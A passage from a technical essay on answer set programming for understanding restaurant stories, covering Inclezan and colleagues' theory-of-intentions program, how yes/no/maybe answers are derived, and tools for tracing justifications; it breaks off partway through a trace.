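| 8–10 | Nicole starts the ordering sub-activity, picks up the menu and puts it down |
| 11 | **Nicole orders lentil soup** |
| 12–13 | Nicole stops the ordering sub-activity; the waitress walks to the kitchen and requests the soup |
| 14–17 | The cook selects a goal, starts an activity, prepares the soup and stops; the waitress picks up the soup |
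| 18 | The waitress walks to the table |
| 19 | **The waitress puts the soup on the table** |
| 20 | **Nicole eats the soup** |
| 21–22 | Nicole starts the payment sub-activity and asks for the bill |
| 23–26 | The waitress walks to the counter, picks up the bill, walks back and puts it on the table |
| 27 | Nicole pays; the waitress stops her activity |
| 28 | Nicole stops the payment sub-activity |
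| 29–30 | Nicole stands up and walks to the entrance |
| 31 | **Nicole leaves** |
| 32 | Nicole stops her activity |

The rules supply 18 of the 23 physical actions. The payment is included because Nicole had a goal that nobody else had achieved, and because her leaving at step 31 with the payment sub-activity still to come would violate the constraint.

The steps don't measure minutes. Eating a bowl of soup takes one step, the same as putting down a menu.

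At step 4, the waitress starts an activity in which she understands an order for lentil soup and serves lentil soup, although Nicole doesn't order until step 11. The program can choose this activity because it reasons from the whole story, including what happens at step 19. It explains a story that is already over and doesn't predict what a waitress will do next, so this detail would look odd in a simulation of a real waitress.

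### The soup on the house

In the other version of the story, the logic form includes the owner's payment, which comes between Nicole's order and the arrival of the soup. The order is at step 11 and the soup arrives at step 19, so the payment can fall on any step from 12 to 18. The program returns an answer set for each of the seven steps.

They otherwise agree, and up to step 20 they mostly match the ordinary story. At step 20, Nicole eats, and the waitress stops her activity instead of waiting to fetch the bill. Then the accounts of Nicole diverge as well:

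| Step | What Nicole does | Components of her main activity completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | eats the soup | 5 |
| 21 | starts the payment sub-activity | 5 |
| 22 | stops the payment sub-activity | 6 |
| 23 | stands up | 7 |
| 24 | walks to the entrance | 8 |
| 25 | leaves | 9 |
| 26 | stops her main activity | (inactive) |

Why start to pay for soup that is free? The answer lies in four of Blount's axioms:

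1. When the next component of an activity is a sub-activity, the next action is to start it. The axiom has no exception for goals that somebody has already achieved, so Nicole starts the payment sub-activity at step 21.
2. The goal of a sub-activity becomes active only if it doesn't hold yet. Nicole is already done with payment, so this goal never becomes active.
3. When a sub-activity is under way and its goal is not active, the next action is to stop it. Nicole does so at step 22.
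4. Stopping a sub-activity in this way counts as completing that component of the larger activity. Her progress goes from 5 to 6, and component 7 is to stand up.

Inclezan and colleagues explain steps 21 and 22 as Nicole realising that her goal is already fulfilled. This is a little strange psychologically, because in the story the waitress tells her before she eats. But starting and stopping are mental actions, and no question about the story depends on them. An earlier abstract by the same team, *Understanding Restaurant Stories Using an ASP Theory of Intentions* (2017), leaves out these mental actions and says that Nicole skips the payment actions and stands up.

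The result depends on payment having its own goal. If asking for the bill and paying were instead ordinary steps in the main plan, between eating and standing up, Nicole would ask for the bill and pay it again, because a free soup doesn't achieve that plan's goal of being satiated and out of the restaurant. If the knowledge base made it impossible to pay a bill twice, she would be unable to leave the table, so her departure would violate the constraint and the program would have no answer set.

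The program can therefore skip only the parts of a plan that its authors gave a goal. If a friend orders for Nicole, the waitress already has her order, so the program can skip the step in which Nicole orders. Sitting down has no goal of its own, so the program would probably fail on a story in which she eats standing at the bar.

Inclezan and colleagues' rules also have trouble with a character who chooses to depart from the plan. In "Nicole enjoyed the soup and left without paying," paying is the sixth component of her activity and leaving is the ninth. Because nobody has paid and her main activity isn't futile, leaving never becomes her next action, and the constraint rules out every account. To cover the story, somebody would have to write another activity for customers who leave without paying, the same remedy that Mueller's scripts needed.

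### The soup that isn't available

In a third story, Nicole sits down and wants to order lentil soup, but it isn't on the menu. The logic form contains the actions of going to the restaurant, sitting down and picking up the menu, followed by an observation that lentil soup is unavailable.

The translator added that Nicole picked up the menu, which the text only implies, and that the observation comes immediately afterwards. Without the second addition, the solver could place the observation later, for example after Nicole had put the menu down and ordered the soup.

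The account is the same as for the ordinary story up to step 9, where Nicole picks up the menu. At step 10 she learns that there is no lentil soup, which makes her activity futile, so she stops it. Her goal of being satiated and out is still active, and at step 11 the program infers that she replans.

The program concludes nothing further, which leaves open whether Nicole orders something else or goes home hungry. Mueller's method would also have stopped early here, since it fills in a script only up to the last action mentioned, but it couldn't represent that Nicole had given up on the soup and still wanted dinner.

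This story also has several answer sets, which differ in when the soup became unavailable. The program assumes the soup was available at first, so something must have made it unavailable. Blount's definition of a model allows only as many unobserved outside events as the observations require, so the answer sets don't add others. The same kind of reasoning produces the two explanations of the story in which the waitress brings miso soup.

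### What the extra machinery costs

An older theory of intentions, which Chitta Baral and Gelfond published in 2005, covers agents that intend to carry out a sequence of actions. These agents act without delay and don't give up, but their plans have no goals. The newer theory adds goals and rules for selecting, achieving and abandoning them.

The extra rules add very little for ordinary stories, in which Nicole will order, eat, pay and leave if she just persists with her plan. They matter when the soup is free because, under the older theory, she has no reason to stop intending to pay. Anyone checking the premises behind an answer has to read or trust these rules, but only once, since they contain nothing about restaurants.

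The solver's work grows with the length of the time line and the size of the menu. A rule with variables is shorthand for many copies, and with five story steps and 33 reasoning steps, the rule that keeps events in order already stands for 5,610 of them. A waiter's activity specifies both the dish the waiter believes the customer ordered and the dish the waiter serves, so the program can represent misunderstandings. For one waiter and one customer, there are four such activities with two soups on the menu and 400 with 20 dishes, and the solver has to choose one.

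Deeper nesting makes the time line longer, because a character spends one step starting each sub-activity and another stopping it. In the ordinary story, Nicole's two sub-activities add four mental actions. One of them happens at the same time as an action by the waitress, so a flat plan would shorten the time line from 33 steps to about 30. These few extra steps are worthwhile because nesting makes it possible to handle a free meal. Giving every item in the plan its own goal would add more steps, and each goal would also need rules for when it holds.

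Still, this effort grows more slowly with the number of exceptions than it does with Mueller's script method. Ten exceptions might need ten sets of rules about effects, goals and futility, which the solver can then combine, while the script method might need a thousand scripts. Inclezan and colleagues call their approach the first scalable one for exceptional stories, and the description fits in this sense, though that doesn't mean the knowledge base is easy to write.

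### What the program takes for granted

Some of the assumptions come from the theory of intentions. Blount requires that an agent's observations are correct, that it normally notices every relevant outside event, and that it pursues one main goal at a time. In story understanding, the first assumption means that whatever the text reports is true. The program has no way to handle a waitress who jokes that the soup is on the house and later brings the bill. Blount and colleagues list support for multiple goals as future work.

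The largest assumption Inclezan and colleagues make is that a broad knowledge base already exists, with the effects and preconditions of many actions. They regard building it as a separate research problem. Their own knowledge base was a small core about restaurants. Whenever a story needed an action or fluent that was missing, they added it and proceeded as if it had been there from the start.

The runs are good evidence that the theory of intentions can represent a free meal or a missing dish, given suitable rules. But the people who wrote the knowledge base had already seen the stories, so the runs are no evidence that one written beforehand would have contained those rules. Testing that would require freezing the knowledge base and then running it on stories its writers hadn't read.

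In *RestKB*, a later paper on the same domain, Inclezan (2019) tries to make the rules reusable. She divides the restaurant knowledge into modules and argues that many of their actions, such as entering, going and requesting, also occur outside restaurants. She hopes the modules can become the foundation of a general knowledge base organised around VerbNet, a catalogue of English verbs. The work of writing them would then serve many domains.

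The activities are harder to reuse. For a visit to the dentist, somebody would have to write new plans and goals for the patient, the receptionist and the dentist. Inclezan and colleagues suggest that software could learn a rigid script from data and its actions could then be divided among the characters who perform them. They think it is much harder to decide which parts of a plan should have their own goals, and in the soup story that decision determines whether Nicole pays.

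## From answer sets to yes, no or maybe

An answer set for the soup story is a long list of actions and fluents, each with a step number. To get an answer from it, Inclezan and colleagues add the question to the program as one more fact. "Did Nicole pay for the soup?" becomes:

```
question(occur(pay(nicole, b))).
```

Three rules then work out the answer. Slightly shortened, they are:

```
answer(occur(A), yes) :- question(occur(A)), physical_action(A),
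                         step(T), occurs(A, T).
maybe(A) :- physical_action(A), step(T), not -occurs(A, T).
answer(occur(A), no)  :- question(occur(A)), physical_action(A),
                         not answer(occur(A), yes), not maybe(A).
```

### What a "no" requires

Under the first rule, the answer is "yes" if the action occurs at any step. In the ordinary story, Nicole pays at step 27, so the answer to whether she paid is "yes".

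The answer can be "no" only if the program has established, for every step of the time line, that A did not happen then. Answering "no" whenever the answer isn't "yes" would confuse the two kinds of "not", and the second rule prevents this. Its condition `not -occurs(A, T)` holds if the program hasn't established that A did not happen at step T. If the condition holds for even one step, A might have happened, so `maybe(A)` holds and the third rule can't give a "no".

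The text supplies very little of this. Even the sentence "Nicole didn't pay" would become a fact about a single story step. The knowledge base supplies more, because in the theory of intentions by Blount (2013), an action that is impossible at some step does not occur at that step. But people also leave undone many things that they could have done. To cover those, Blount has another rule:

```
-occurs(A, T) :- not occurs(A, T).
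```

This is a closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the program can't derive as false. Here it means that if nothing in the program makes an action occur at a step, the action didn't occur then. Inclezan and colleagues don't print this rule, but they report definite "no" answers, so their program presumably contains it or something equivalent.

Take a time line with only three steps, 0 to 2, and no payment in the story:

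| What the program has to go on | Steps at which non-payment is established | Does `maybe` hold? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about payment | none | yes | none |
| A report that Nicole didn't pay at step 1 | 1 | yes, because of steps 0 and 2 | none |
| The closed-world assumption | 0, 1 and 2 | no | "no" |

The answer is missing in the first two rows because the printed rules never return "maybe" as an answer and only use it to block a "no".

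Under the closed-world assumption, the first two rows can't arise for any action in the knowledge base. At each step the action either occurs or explicitly doesn't, so `maybe(A)` holds exactly when the answer is "yes". The third rule then amounts to "no unless yes", the rule it was meant to improve on. The extra rules do, however, make the assumption a separate premise, which a sceptic can find and restrict to certain actions or steps. The premise is safe only if the other rules in the knowledge base derive every action that would have happened.

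A story that stops halfway causes trouble. In the story where lentil soup isn't on the menu, the account is meant to leave open what Nicole does next. But the three rules and the closed-world assumption answer "no" to the question "Did Nicole leave the restaurant?", because she doesn't leave at any step. This answer is correct for the part of the evening the story covers, but it sounds as if she stayed.

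One remedy would be to apply the assumption only up to the last event in the text. The program would then correctly leave open whether she left. But in the story with the free soup, it might also leave open whether she paid. If the time line continued after she left, the program would need another reason to rule out that she came back and paid, so somebody would have to mark which stories are complete.

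### True in every answer set, or only in some

The three rules are part of the program, so they give a separate answer in each answer set. The seven answer sets for the free soup differ in when the owner pays, but the answer to "Did Nicole pay?" is "no" in all of them, so the question can be answered without knowing which set is right.

*RestKB* lists eight types of question that the program can handle, including when an action occurred, which goal a person was pursuing at the time, and what value a fluent had. Some questions have different answers in different answer sets. One is whether the bill was already paid when the cook prepared the soup. The cook does this at step 16, and a payment takes effect one step after it occurs. The bill was therefore paid by then in the four answer sets with a payment at steps 12 to 15, and unpaid in the other three.

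A conclusion is a cautious consequence of the program if it holds in every answer set, and a brave consequence if it holds in at least one. Only a cautious consequence should be called the answer, because it follows from the premises however the open points are resolved. A brave consequence is possible given the premises, but its opposite may be possible too.

It matters whether one asks the question before or after comparing the answer sets. Checking each answer set for a payment by the owner first gives "yes" seven times, which is the right result. If one first kept only the statements common to all seven, the "yes" would be lost, because each answer set puts the payment at a different step and no payment would be left.

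### The wrong soup

The ordinary rules can't account for the story in which Nicole orders lentil soup and gets miso. If everyone understands everyone else, the cook makes lentil soup and there is no miso for the waitress to bring, so the program has no answer set.

For such cases the program uses CR-Prolog, which extends ASP with rules that the solver may apply only when it can't find an answer set without them. Blount includes one that lets the program assume unreported outside events, but only as many as it needs.

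The event it needs here is `interference`. In *RestKB*, two rules describe its effect on a request. In the notation used so far:

```
holds(informed(R, X, P), T+1) :- occurs(request(P, X, R), T),
                                 -occurs(interference, T).
1 { holds(informed(R, Y, P), T+1) : thing(Y), Y != X } 1 :-
                                 occurs(request(P, X, R), T),
                                 occurs(interference, T).
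```

If person P requests X from R and nothing interferes, R understands that P wants X. If something interferes, R understands exactly one other thing instead. An order is a kind of request, so the two rules cover both Nicole's order and the waitress's request to the cook. The first rule also depends on the closed-world assumption. Stories don't mention that nothing interfered, so without this assumption we could never infer that a waitress understood an order.

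One interference is enough to explain the miso, so the solver discards accounts with two. In the 2018 program, the interference can garble either the order at step 11 or the request to the cook at step 13, which gives two answer sets. In the first, the waitress hears "miso" and requests miso. In the second, she hears and requests lentil soup, but the cook hears "miso".

Zhang and colleagues get four explanations for the same story. In their version, interference can also affect the cook's preparing the food and the waitress's picking it up, so there are two more places where the soup can go wrong. The question "Did the waitress request lentil soup?" has these answers:

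| What went wrong | Did she request lentil soup? | 2018 program | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waitress misheard Nicole | no | included | included |
| The cook misheard the waitress | yes | included | included |
| The cook prepared the wrong soup | yes | not considered | included |
| The waitress picked up the wrong soup | yes | not considered | included |

Neither program can settle the question. The number of answer sets depends on how finely the rules divide up the possibilities, so a higher count for "yes" doesn't make it more likely. The count is one to one in the earlier program and three to one in favor of "yes" in the follow-up, although the follow-up adds no information about Nicole's evening.

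Adding rules can also undo an answer that looked certain. In the 2018 program, the cook prepares miso in both answer sets, so the answer to "Did the cook prepare lentil soup?" is "no". In the follow-up, the cook may have prepared the right soup and the waitress may have picked up the wrong one, so the question is open. The earlier "no" followed from its premises, but they left out an ordinary mistake. "True in every answer set" covers only the explanations that somebody wrote rules for, and even the follow-up has no rule for Nicole misspeaking.

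A bare "maybe" would also lose information. In the 2018 program, either the waitress or the cook misheard, but not both, and it is open which one. Answering "maybe" for each of them would leave out the fact that exactly one misheard. Inclezan and colleagues hope to answer questions such as "Why did Nicole receive a wrong order?" by listing both explanations, which would be more useful.

### When there is no answer set

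The program produces too many answer sets for the story about the wrong soup. It can produce none for a story in which a waiter has two customers, as happens in the version by Zhang and colleagues that gives every character goals.

The contradiction comes from three rules. Suppose that a second customer, Dan, arrives at step 9, while the waitress is still serving Nicole:

1. A waiter selects the goal of serving and billing a customer as soon as that customer arrives. The waitress therefore selects this goal for Dan at step 9.
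2. Nobody can select a goal while another of their goals is active. The waitress's goal for Nicole is active, so selecting one for Dan is impossible.
3. Impossible actions do not occur. The waitress therefore does not select the goal for Dan at step 9.

The program has now derived both of these:

```
 occurs(select(waitress, served_and_billed(dan)), 9).
-occurs(select(waitress, served_and_billed(dan)), 9).
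```

No answer set can contain both. If Nicole and Dan arrive together, the result is the same, because another rule forbids selecting two goals at once. Assuming an interference doesn't help either, since it can garble an order but can't allow the waitress to have a second goal.

The contradiction is only about what the waitress intends, but it leaves the program unable to answer any question, even "Did Nicole order lentil soup?" when the text states that she did. This is a drastic failure for such an ordinary situation, but it is hard to miss because the solver reports that there is no answer set. The report doesn't identify the rule at fault.

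Zhang and colleagues also describe a mixed version, in which the customer has goals but the waiter follows a fixed sequence of actions. This contradiction disappears because a waiter without goals can't have two conflicting ones. But the mixed version can wrongly conclude that the waitress brought the bill. She has no goal whose completion would make her stop, so she continues the sequence and fetches the bill even if somebody has already paid it.

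This error is harder to catch because the program still returns an answer set, the question rules find the action in it, and the resulting "yes" looks like a correct one. To notice the mistake, someone has to already know the right answer or go through the reasoning. For a program whose main advantage is that people can check it, returning no answer set is a better failure than a wrong "yes", provided that whatever reads the solver's output reports that there was none.

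### When "no" means everything else

*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* presents LLM2LAS, a system that learns its rules from examples and reads its answers off in a different way. It translates a yes-or-no question into a logical statement, looks for that statement in the answer sets, and applies three criteria:

- If there is at least one answer set and the statement is in all of them, the answer is "yes".
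- If there is at least one answer set and the statement is in some but not all of them, the answer is "maybe".
- Otherwise, the answer is "no".

This has one clear advantage over the 2018 rules, which give an answer within each answer set and leave it to the user to combine them. The weak point is "otherwise". The 2018 rules give a "no" only when they have established that an action didn't happen, whereas here "no" is whatever is left over:

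| Situation | 2018 rules | LLM2LAS |
|---|---|---|
| The action occurs in every answer set | "yes" in each | "yes" |
| It occurs in some of them | "yes" in some, "no" in others | "maybe" |
| It occurs in none, and each establishes that it didn't happen | "no" in each | "no" |
| It occurs in none, and none establishes that it didn't happen | no answer | "no" |
| There is no answer set | no answer | "no" |

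(The second and third rows assume that the 2018 program includes the closed-world assumption.)

The ordinary soup story, with the knowledge base in *RestKB*, is an example of the fourth row. Suppose someone asks "Did Nicole tip the waitress?" and the translator turns this into the action `tip(nicole, waitress)`. *RestKB* has 19 classes of action, including greeting, grasping and reading the menu, but none for tipping. The story's only answer set contains no tip.

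By the LLM2LAS criteria, the answer is "no", because there is an answer set and the statement isn't in it. The 2018 rules also don't give a "yes", because no tip occurs at any step. But their rule for "no" has the condition `physical_action(A)`, and tipping isn't among the physical actions the program defines, so the rule doesn't apply and there is no answer. The closed-world assumption doesn't change this, because it too covers only actions the program defines.

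It is better for the program to give no answer here, because it has no rules about tips and so no basis for concluding whether Nicole left one. Human readers may well think she did, since the restaurant script recorded by Bower, Black and Turner includes a tip.

The last row is worse. Under the LLM2LAS criteria, the program for Nicole and Dan would give the answer "no" to "Did Nicole order lentil soup?", which contradicts the text, and also to "Did Nicole go to the restaurant?" An obvious failure would become a series of definite but wrong answers. The paper explains that a story without answer sets is infeasible under the rules, but the answers these criteria produce don't show this.

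The condition "at least one answer set" does prevent the opposite error. Without it, every question would get a "yes" when there are no answer sets, because any statement is then trivially in all of them. A fourth outcome, such as "no consistent account", would avoid both errors and require one extra check. A second check, for actions that appear nowhere in the rules, would handle the case of the tip.

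Neither gap matters much for the short test stories that LLM2LAS works on, which are mostly about people walking between rooms and picking things up. These stories report nearly every relevant event, while stories about restaurants leave out far more.

For questions that begin with words like "who", "what" or "where", LLM2LAS instead collects every match from every answer set. This amounts to brave reasoning, though the output isn't labelled that way. In the story with the miso soup, "What did the waitress request from the cook?" would return both lentil soup and miso soup. The two answers come from competing explanations, but someone who sees only the list could easily conclude that she asked for both.

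## Tracing an answer back to its premises

All seven answer sets for the free soup contain the answer "no", but not the reasons for it. A reader who doubts the answer needs to know which rules and facts led to it.

### Why every conclusion has a trace

In a normal program, every rule has exactly one statement in its head. Each answer set of such a program is the least model of the program's reduct with respect to that set, which one can build in rounds, starting from the facts. If we number each statement by the round in which it first appears, the rule that added it used only statements with lower numbers. Anyone who follows the conditions backwards therefore can't go round in a circle, and ends at facts or at rules whose only conditions were `not` expressions. These expressions hold because the statements in them are missing from the answer set.

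Every conclusion therefore has a non-circular derivation from facts and from the absence of other statements. Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008), in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, define the trace as a graph, which they call an off-line justification because the tracing starts only when the answer set is complete. Its nodes are statements marked true or false, and its arrows follow these rules:

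- A true statement points to all the conditions of one rule that yields it.
- A false statement points to failed conditions that together disable every rule that could yield it, with none to spare.
- The end points are facts, statements that no rule can yield, and assumptions.

Statements may support each other in a circle only if they are false. If the only evidence for a payment is a receipt and the only evidence for the receipt is the payment, each is false because the other is.

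Here is the trace for `pays` in the three-line program about an ordinary meal:

```
pays: true, by the rule "pays :- ate, not free"
   ate: true, a fact
   free: false, because its only rule needs on_the_house
      on_the_house: false, because no fact or rule yields it
```

Explanations need assumptions when a program leaves something open. In the program where either the customer or the owner paid the bill, one answer set has the customer paying. Her payment is justified by the owner not paying, which is in turn justified by her payment. Pontelli and colleagues break this circle by assuming, without further justification, that the owner didn't pay. They allow this only for statements left undecided by the well-founded model, which settles whatever it can without guessing. The assumptions must also be enough to settle everything else. Here one is enough, because if the owner didn't pay,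 the customer did.

### The trace for "Nicole did not pay"

Inclezan and colleagues print their program's output for the free soup example but no trace. The trace here is assembled from their rules and Blount's theory of intentions, for the answer set in which the owner pays at step 15. "Absence" marks something that holds because nothing in the program supports the opposite.

| Node | Statement | Rests on | Source |
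|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner paid the bill at story step 2 | | text |
| 2 | Story step 2 falls on reasoning step 15 | | rule (a choice) |
| 3 | The owner pays at step 15 | 1, 2 | rule |
| 4 | The bill is paid at step 16 | 3 | rule |
| 5 | Nothing makes the bill unpaid again | | absence |
| 6 | The bill is still paid at step 21 | 4, 5 | default (inertia) |
| 7 | Nicole is done with payment at step 21 | 6 | rule |
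| 8 | Nicole eats the soup at step 20 | | text |
| 9 | Nicole starts the payment sub-activity at step 21 | 8 | rule |
| 10 | The sub-activity's goal is not active at step 22 | 7 | default (inertia) |
| 11 | Nicole stops the sub-activity at step 22 | 9, 10 | rule |
| 12 | Paying is never Nicole's next action | 11 | absence |
| 13 | Nothing yields a payment by Nicole at any step | 12 | absence |
| 14 | Nicole does not pay at any step | 13 | default (closed world) |
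| 15 | The answer is "no" | 14 | rule |

Node 10 is a default because the goal was inactive from the beginning. Starting the sub-activity would normally activate the goal, but node 7 prevents that.

A sceptic can now find the premise they dispute. Someone who thinks the waitress was joking disputes node 1, which rests on a translator's interpretation of the text. Someone who thinks Nicole left money on the table anyway disputes the closed-world assumption in node 14. Inclezan and colleagues don't print the rule behind node 7, but it must count Nicole as done with payment even if somebody else paid, because node 7 would not follow if the rule counted only her own payments.

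The constraint against unjustified actions has no node because a constraint has no head and so derives nothing. It rules out unjustified payments that enter an account through the logic form rather than through the rules about plans. Suppose the translator had mistakenly recorded that Nicole also paid, just before leaving. Paying is never her next action (node 12), so the constraint would discard every account containing that payment. The program would then have no answer set, instead of giving a false "yes".

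### Taking a premise away

If we delete node 1 and leave everything else alone, the answer changes:

| | With the owner's payment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill at step 21 | paid | unpaid |
| The goal of being done with payment at step 22 | inactive | active |
| What Nicole does at step 22 | stops the sub-activity | asks for the bill |
| What Nicole does at step 27 | nothing, since she has left | pays |
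| Did Nicole pay? | no | yes |

Deleting the report that Nicole ate the soup leaves the answer as "no", even though that report (node 8) is also in the trace. Eating is the next action in her plan once the soup is on the table, so the rules still imply that she eats it at step 20. The premises in a trace are sufficient for the conclusion, but some of them may not be necessary. To find out whether a premise is necessary, a sceptic has to remove it and run the solver again.

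### Tools that produce traces

Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, survey 15 methods for explaining the results of logic programs. They illustrate several with a program about a 25-year-old donkey. Donkeys over ten count as old, old ones get sold if they aren't musicians, and any donkey that doesn't get sold becomes a musician. In the answer set where the donkey is sold, three tools explain the sale differently:

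| Tool | Why is the donkey sold? |
|---|---|
| xASP2 | It is a donkey, it is old because it is 25, and we assume it is not a musician |
| xclingo | It is a donkey and it is old |
| s(CASP) | It is a donkey, it is old because it is 25, and there is no evidence that it is a musician, on the assumption that it is sold |

xASP2, from 2024, builds on off-line justifications. It computes the well-founded model, looks for a minimal set of further statements to assume false, and then derives the conclusion from these and the facts.

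s(CASP) doesn't compute an answer set first. It starts from the question, looks for a rule that could yield the answer, then looks for rules that could yield that rule's conditions, and so on. The successful search is itself the proof tree. It also avoids writing out a copy of each rule for every individual. Basu and Gupta (2021), in *Natural Language Question Answering with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, use it to answer questions about texts and pictures, partly because each answer comes with its justification.

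*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, a tool that lets programmers attach a sentence to each rule, written as a comment that an ordinary solver ignores. The tool assembles these sentences into explanation trees, and the programmer chooses which conclusions to explain and which rules to include. A reader who doesn't know ASP could see "the bill was already paid" instead of the line of code another tool would print.

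The second version of xclingo uses support graphs (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023, *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*). In a support graph, each statement in the answer set has its own rule, and arrows lead to the statement from that rule's conditions that have no `not`. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that their encoding produces exactly the non-circular support graphs, and that every answer set has at least one.

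The converse can fail for programs with "or" in the head of a rule. Suppose a program has two rules, "Nicole or Dan paid" and "Nicole or Sam paid". The set in which both Nicole and Dan paid has a non-circular graph, where Dan's payment comes from the first rule and Nicole's from the second. But it isn't an answer set, because Nicole's payment alone satisfies both rules. For such programs, a complete set of traces doesn't guarantee that the solver's output is right.

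xclingo would do badly on the free soup. The rule for answering "no" has conditions that someone asked the question and that paying is a physical action, and the rest of its conditions begin with `not`. The support graph leaves those out. The explanation would therefore be that Nicole didn't pay because someone asked whether she did and paying is a physical action. The owner, the bill and the stopped sub-activity would all be missing. Asking xclingo about node 14 directly wouldn't help, because the closed-world rule also depends on a `not`.

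The other two tools, s(CASP) and xASP2, can explain absences. According to the survey, s(CASP) doesn't support choice rules, which the restaurant program uses to place the story's events on the longer timeline, so someone would first have to rewrite those rules. xASP2 supports choice rules and looks like the best fit.

All three explain one answer set at a time, but a cautious "no" depends on all seven. The survey by Eiter and colleagues describes a workaround, which is to add a constraint that discards every answer set with the answer "no" and then ask why none are left. Debugging tools can return a smallest group of conflicting rules. In 2025, Eiter and Geibinger published a formal proof system for conclusions that hold in every answer set. For a pattern in a chosen group of answer sets, such as the four in which the bill was paid before the cook made the soup, one still has to collect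 the explanations separately.

Some recent tools instead list the statements that are true in some answer sets but not all. The user can require or forbid each statement and see which answer sets remain. Researchers extended this approach to planning problems in 2025. In the miso story, requiring that the waitress misheard Nicole would leave only one of the 2018 program's two explanations.

### Absences, choices and constraints

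A "no" has to hold at every step, so its trace must explain, for each step, why every rule that could yield a payment fails. The account of the free soup runs from step 0 to step 26, so node 14 stands for at least 27 statements. Pontelli and colleagues show that the immediate reason for any one of them can be found quickly, but few people would want to read all 27.

Someone who asks why Nicole didn't pay probably wants to know what made this meal different from an ordinary one. Contrastive explanation, which Eiter, Geibinger and Oetsch applied to answer sets in 2023, is designed for such questions. It looks for a program that keeps as many of the original rules as possible but in which the expected outcome occurs, and reports the relevant differences. For Nicole, the obvious candidate is the program without the owner's payment. The resulting explanation, that she would have paid if the owner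 hadn't, answers the question much better than a list of 27 absences.

Contrastive explanation also helps with constraints. Suppose we add a constraint to the donkey program that no donkey over 21 can be a musician. The donkey is 25, so it has to be sold. The support graph for the sale doesn't change, because it contains only rules that yield a conclusion, but the constraint is now the reason there is no alternative. If a user asks "why sold rather than a musician?", the contrastive method shows that the donkey could have been a musician without the constraint.

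The soup story has a similar case at step 4, where the waitress chooses an activity. The choice rule doesn't favour lentil soup over any other dish. But she puts lentil soup on the table at step 19, and the constraint wouldn't allow that if she were planning to serve something else, so the other dishes are ruled out. If a trace stopped at the choice rule, the conclusion that she chose lentil soup would look arbitrary even though it is forced.

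Some choices are arbitrary. The owner could have paid at any step from 12 to 18, and there is no reason to prefer step 15. Eiter and colleagues write in their survey that when a statement rests on a free choice, "there is no better explanation". A tool should mark such nodes clearly, or readers may think the program inferred the exact step.

### Several traces, and long ones

The text and Nicole's plan each support the statement that she eats, so everything that depends on it has two traces. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, give a minimal example in which a statement has two correct justifications because it is both a fact and the head of a rule whose condition holds.

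The number of traces can grow quickly. *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (2025) notes that an explanation in the style of xclingo is determined by the rule assigned to each statement. If 20 statements each have two possible rules and the choices don't interfere, there are 2²⁰ explanations, more than a million. A tool has to pick one or a few to display, for example the shortest. If a sceptic refutes a premise in the displayed trace, another trace may still support the answer.

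Length is a problem even with a single trace. Inertia adds a statement for every step through which a fluent persists, so recording that the bill stays paid from step 16 to step 21 takes six statements. Printing the graph as a tree makes the trace longer still, because a shared premise is repeated under each conclusion that uses it. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (Gemou and Lamprou, 2025) shows part of an xclingo tree for a diagnosis of chickenpox, in which loss of appetite appears three times in 16 lines. In the worst case, where each of 20 levels uses the one below it twice, a graph with 21 nodes becomes a tree with over a million end points.

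One way to shorten a trace, which Fandinno and Schulz describe, is to leave out the intermediate steps and keep only the facts and the `not` conditions. With xclingo, the programmer can leave rules out of the trace. Shorter traces are easier to read, but readers can't dispute a premise they aren't shown. If the soup trace left out node 7, for example, readers wouldn't see the rule that lets the owner's payment count as Nicole's.

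### Testing traces on people

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested whether shorter traces help readers. Online participants learned to classify fictional flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example as slow-growing or not. For each domain, they saw two positive examples with explanations from xclingo, then classified six new cases without explanations.

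One group saw the full traces. A second saw traces without details that made no difference, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. A third saw traces that grouped alternatives with the same effect, such as "water or mud" for two habitats that both meant the plant needed water. The fourth group saw traces with both changes.

Participants who saw grouped alternatives, with or without details removed, classified the new cases more accurately than those who saw the full traces. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). Removing details didn't significantly improve accuracy. Only the group with both changes answered significantly faster than the group with full traces, so the data don't establish that removal alone saves time, although Saribatur and colleagues credit it with the faster answers. Neither change significantly affected how confident people were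 or how useful they found the explanations.

The samples were small and uneven, with 44 participants in the group that saw both changes and between 15 and 19 in each of the other three. The paper gives a total of 99 participants, but the four groups add up to 97.

For checking answers, the bigger limitation is the task. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't establish that a trace is better than none. Participants also had to learn a rule from correct explanations, whereas a sceptic has to find the faulty premise in an explanation that may be wrong. One could test this by giving people traces with planted errors and counting how many they find. Some of those traces would need to rely on a fact being absent. The experiment avoided such cases by using explicit negation for the negative condition in the cactus rules, because xclingo can't explain `not`.

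### A sound trace to a false answer

A trace is sound if every step follows from the program's rules and facts. The answer can still be false, and how easy that is to notice depends on where the error is.

Basu and Gupta's program correctly answered 93.7% of 45,157 questions about images of simple objects. When they examined the 2,843 errors, they found that most came from the component that detects objects, which sometimes missed a half-hidden object or mistook a shadow for an object. The program could therefore reason correctly and still give a wrong answer because it started from false facts about the picture. Someone with the picture and the trace could find the mistake by comparing them.

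The chickenpox diagnosis contains a questionable rule. Gemou and Lamprou's tree derives a high fever from a mild fever, and the mild fever from a loss of appetite, so a patient who has lost their appetite would count as having a high fever. The problem is hard to see from the program's accuracy, since it got 95% of its chickenpox cases right, but a doctor reading the tree would probably object at once.

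An error that isn't in the trace at all is much harder to find. Zhang and colleagues describe a story in which Nicole is in a hurry. As soon as the waitress puts the soup on the table, Nicole pays in cash and says she doesn't need the bill. A reader would conclude that the waitress didn't bring the bill, but the mixed version of their program, which gives goals only to the customer, outputs that she did.

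In that version, the waitress follows Baral and Gelfond's older theory of intentions, in which people act without delay and don't give up. She intends a sequence of 11 actions, of which putting the soup on the table is the seventh. The trace for the false answer runs roughly like this:

```
She puts the bill on the table (action 11)       default
   She has walked back to the table (10)         default
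      She has picked up the bill (9)             default
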